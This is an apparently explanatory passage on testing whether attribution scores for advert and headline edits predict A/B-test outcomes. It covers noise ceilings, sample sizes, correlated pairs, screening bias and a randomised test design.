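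A standard way to improve a noisy estimate of a single effect is to use the results of many experiments, as *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) explains. In the simplest version, the analyst moves each measured effect towards the average of all effects, and moves it further when the measurement is noisier. With a reliability of 0.49 and an average effect of zero, a measured gain of 0.6 points becomes about 0.3.

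### How many edits?

A correlation from a small sample is very uncertain. The usual 95% interval for a correlation $r$ from $n$ independent pairs is $\tanh\left(\operatorname{artanh}(r) \pm 1.96/\sqrt{n-3}\right)$. For a correlation of 0.30, the interval runs from 0.02 to 0.53 with 50 pairs, from 0.17 to 0.42 with 200, and from 0.24 to 0.36 with 1,000.

The tester also has to decide whether to use traffic for more edits or for more views per edit. Suppose a method's score changes correlate at 0.30 with the true effects, and the tester wants an 80% chance of distinguishing the observed correlation from zero.

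| Views per version | Noise ceiling | Expected correlation | Edits needed | Total views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.29 | 0.09 | about 1,000 | 2 million |
| 10,000 | 0.70 | 0.21 | about 180 | 3.6 million |
| 100,000 | 0.95 | 0.29 | about 95 | 19 million |

Many small tests use traffic more efficiently than a few large ones. But each edit takes work to prepare, so 10,000 views per version may be the better compromise for a shop with these click rates.

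Ranking two methods calls for a paired comparison, because the same chance errors in the clicks affect both. Suppose the methods reach correlations of 0.30 and 0.45 on the same 50 pairs, and their score changes correlate with each other at 0.9. The interval for the difference between the correlations then runs from about 0.03 to 0.29 and excludes zero, even though the methods' separate intervals overlap widely. Smaller differences need much more data. Distinguishing 0.20 from 0.25 takes about 1,200 pairs when the score changes correlate at 0.8.

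### Pairs that share a control

All these figures assume independent pairs, and pairs that share a control are not independent. If a control gets unusually many clicks by luck, every treatment compared with it looks worse. With equal traffic, the errors of two pairs that share a control have a correlation of 0.5. The pairs also share the control's attribution scores, so one badly scored control can push a group of points in the same direction. The SoMonitor trial had this problem because several modified adverts shared an original.

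Comparing every version with every other produces pairs that aren't independent. Five headlines form ten pairs, but four of the differences determine the other six. The test period used by Jung and An has 38,931 such pairs from 4,305 experiments. Treating the pairs as independent would make the intervals about a third as wide as those based on the number of experiments.

Jung and An avoid this by resampling whole experiments. Applied to attribution methods, their procedure has four steps:

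1. Draw experiments at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original data.
2. Include all the pairs from each experiment drawn, as often as it was drawn.
3. Calculate both methods' correlations on these pairs, and the difference between them.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the differences.

A ranking needs enough data to detect differences in accuracy. With 2,892 headline pairs, one per experiment, the researchers' comparisons could reliably detect differences of 1.65 percentage points. With 600 pairs, they could detect only differences above 3.7 to 5.4 points.

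### What headline archives show

In the Upworthy archive, each version got an average of 3,569 views and 54 clicks, and Ye and colleagues note that nobody calculated in advance how much traffic a test needed. At the average click rate of 1.52%, the standard error of the difference between two versions is about 0.29 percentage points. Jung and An cite a finding that numerals raise click rates in this archive by 5.2%, or about 0.08 percentage points at the average rate. A test would need about 375,000 views per version to have an 80% chance of detecting such an effect, so a single Upworthy test could not reliably confirm scores for numerals even if they were correct.

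In *Anticipating Attention*, Hagar, Diakopoulos and DeWilde (2021) analysed 140,918 Chartbeat tests that had a clear winner. No text feature they report had a correlation above about 0.05 with a headline's success. Their random forest model picked the winner in 61% of two-headline tests and 40% of four-headline tests. Publishers had repeated some tests with exactly the same headlines. The same headline won every time in only 74% of the repeated two-headline tests and 56% of the repeated four-headline tests.

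Some of those reversals may be real. The repeats ran at other times and sometimes on other sites, where readers may have had different preferences. More views per version wouldn't remove this variation, so a ceiling calculated from click counts is too high for a marketer who wants to apply the scores elsewhere.

Accuracy also depends on which comparisons are scored. Jung and An's trained model was right 86.5% of the time on the most clearly separated pair of headlines in each experiment, but a third of the experiments had no pair separated clearly enough to include. When the model had to pick the best of all the headlines in an experiment, it was right 46% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

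Other outcomes are harder to measure than clicks. *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner's Curse* (2026) reports eight tests of popular design changes, such as rounded buttons, with a median of 2.4 million users. Even these tests were too small to give reliable answers about revenue per user or the share of users who bought something. An abstract quoted in Marketing BS's *The inequality of A/B testing* also reports "extremely fat tails" in Bing's experiments, where rare ideas had enormous effects, and a few such edits can determine the Pearson correlation between attribution scores and measured changes.

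The archive's cache fault, which may have affected 22% of the tests (Matias, 2024), adds a little more uncertainty. Seven teams repeated their analyses without the suspect tests, and none of their findings changed materially, but those findings were averages over thousands of tests. For a single affected test, the usual formula understates the noise, so a study of edit pairs should leave the suspect tests out.

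### Edits that people chose to make

No archive of past tests is a fair sample of possible edits. According to Nieman Lab, Upworthy's writers were encouraged to write 25 headlines for each story, but an average of only 4.3 per story reached a test. Ye and colleagues say editors picked the versions they thought most promising. Testing the rejected headlines might have shown whether the scores can identify bad ones.

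Screening also changes the correlation. Suppose score changes have a correlation of 0.50 with outcome changes across all possible edits, and a shop tests only the half with the higher score changes. The correlation among the tested edits falls to about 0.33, even though the scores are as good as before. Correcting for noise doesn't solve this and can make the estimate worse. In one of Schultzberg's examples, where the offline scores are noisy too, screening leaves less variation in them than the correction subtracts. The corrected squared correlation is then 1, when the true value is 0.6.

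Mixing different kinds of edit can produce a correlation that is absent within each kind. Suppose minor wording edits change both the score and the outcome a little, while full redesigns change both a lot. Schultzberg constructs a case like this in which the squared correlation is 0 within each group and 0.81 when the groups are combined. In that case, the scores would not help a marketer choose between two wordings.

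### A better test

A shop that runs its own experiments can avoid most of these problems by choosing the edits at random.

1. **Use new data.** The shop should stop training the model and compute the scores before the experiments begin. If the model has already learned from the same clicks, its scores may contain the same chance errors as the outcomes. In Schultzberg's simulations, a correlation of 0.3 between the two sets of errors raised the average estimate of the squared correlation from 0.61 to 0.86, when the true value was 0.60. Jung and An trained on headlines from before October 2014 and tested on later ones. Because the archive is public, they also checked whether their base model had memorised it. Given the first half of 600 headlines, the model completed only 0.17% of them word for word.

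2. **Draw the edits at random.** On each page, the shop can divide the parts into three equal groups by score, pick a group at random, and then pick a part from it. The replacement should come at random from a list of readable alternatives, prepared by someone who hasn't seen the scores. This brings in edits that remove high-scoring parts, which a marketer following the scores would never make.

3. **Change one part at a time where possible.** Each edit should have its own control, so that the pairs are independent. If a price appears in both the text and the picture, changing both counts as one edit.

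4. **Fix the plan in advance.** The plan should state the number of edits, the views per version, the statistic, the direction of subtraction and the reasons for excluding a test. Jung and An wrote down their main comparison before running it and recorded every later change with its date. They then reported that their preferred training method had failed to beat the strongest alternative. Researchers without a website can use the Upworthy Research Archive, which offers 4,873 experiments for exploration and a separate set for testing hypotheses.

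5. **Measure the ceiling.** Splitting each experiment's visitors into two random halves gives two measurements of every outcome change. The correlation between the halves gives the ceiling for the full data, by the same formula as for the reporter assay. The report can then show it beside the correlations for the scores and for the model's predicted changes.

If the scores pass and the shop starts publishing high-scoring edits without testing them, it will no longer notice when the scores stop working. Schultzberg simulated a sudden change after which very high offline scores were associated with worse outcomes. Monitoring only the edits that still went through A/B tests detected the problem in 1.7% of simulations. Testing a random 40% of the edits that would otherwise have skipped testing detected it in 96%.
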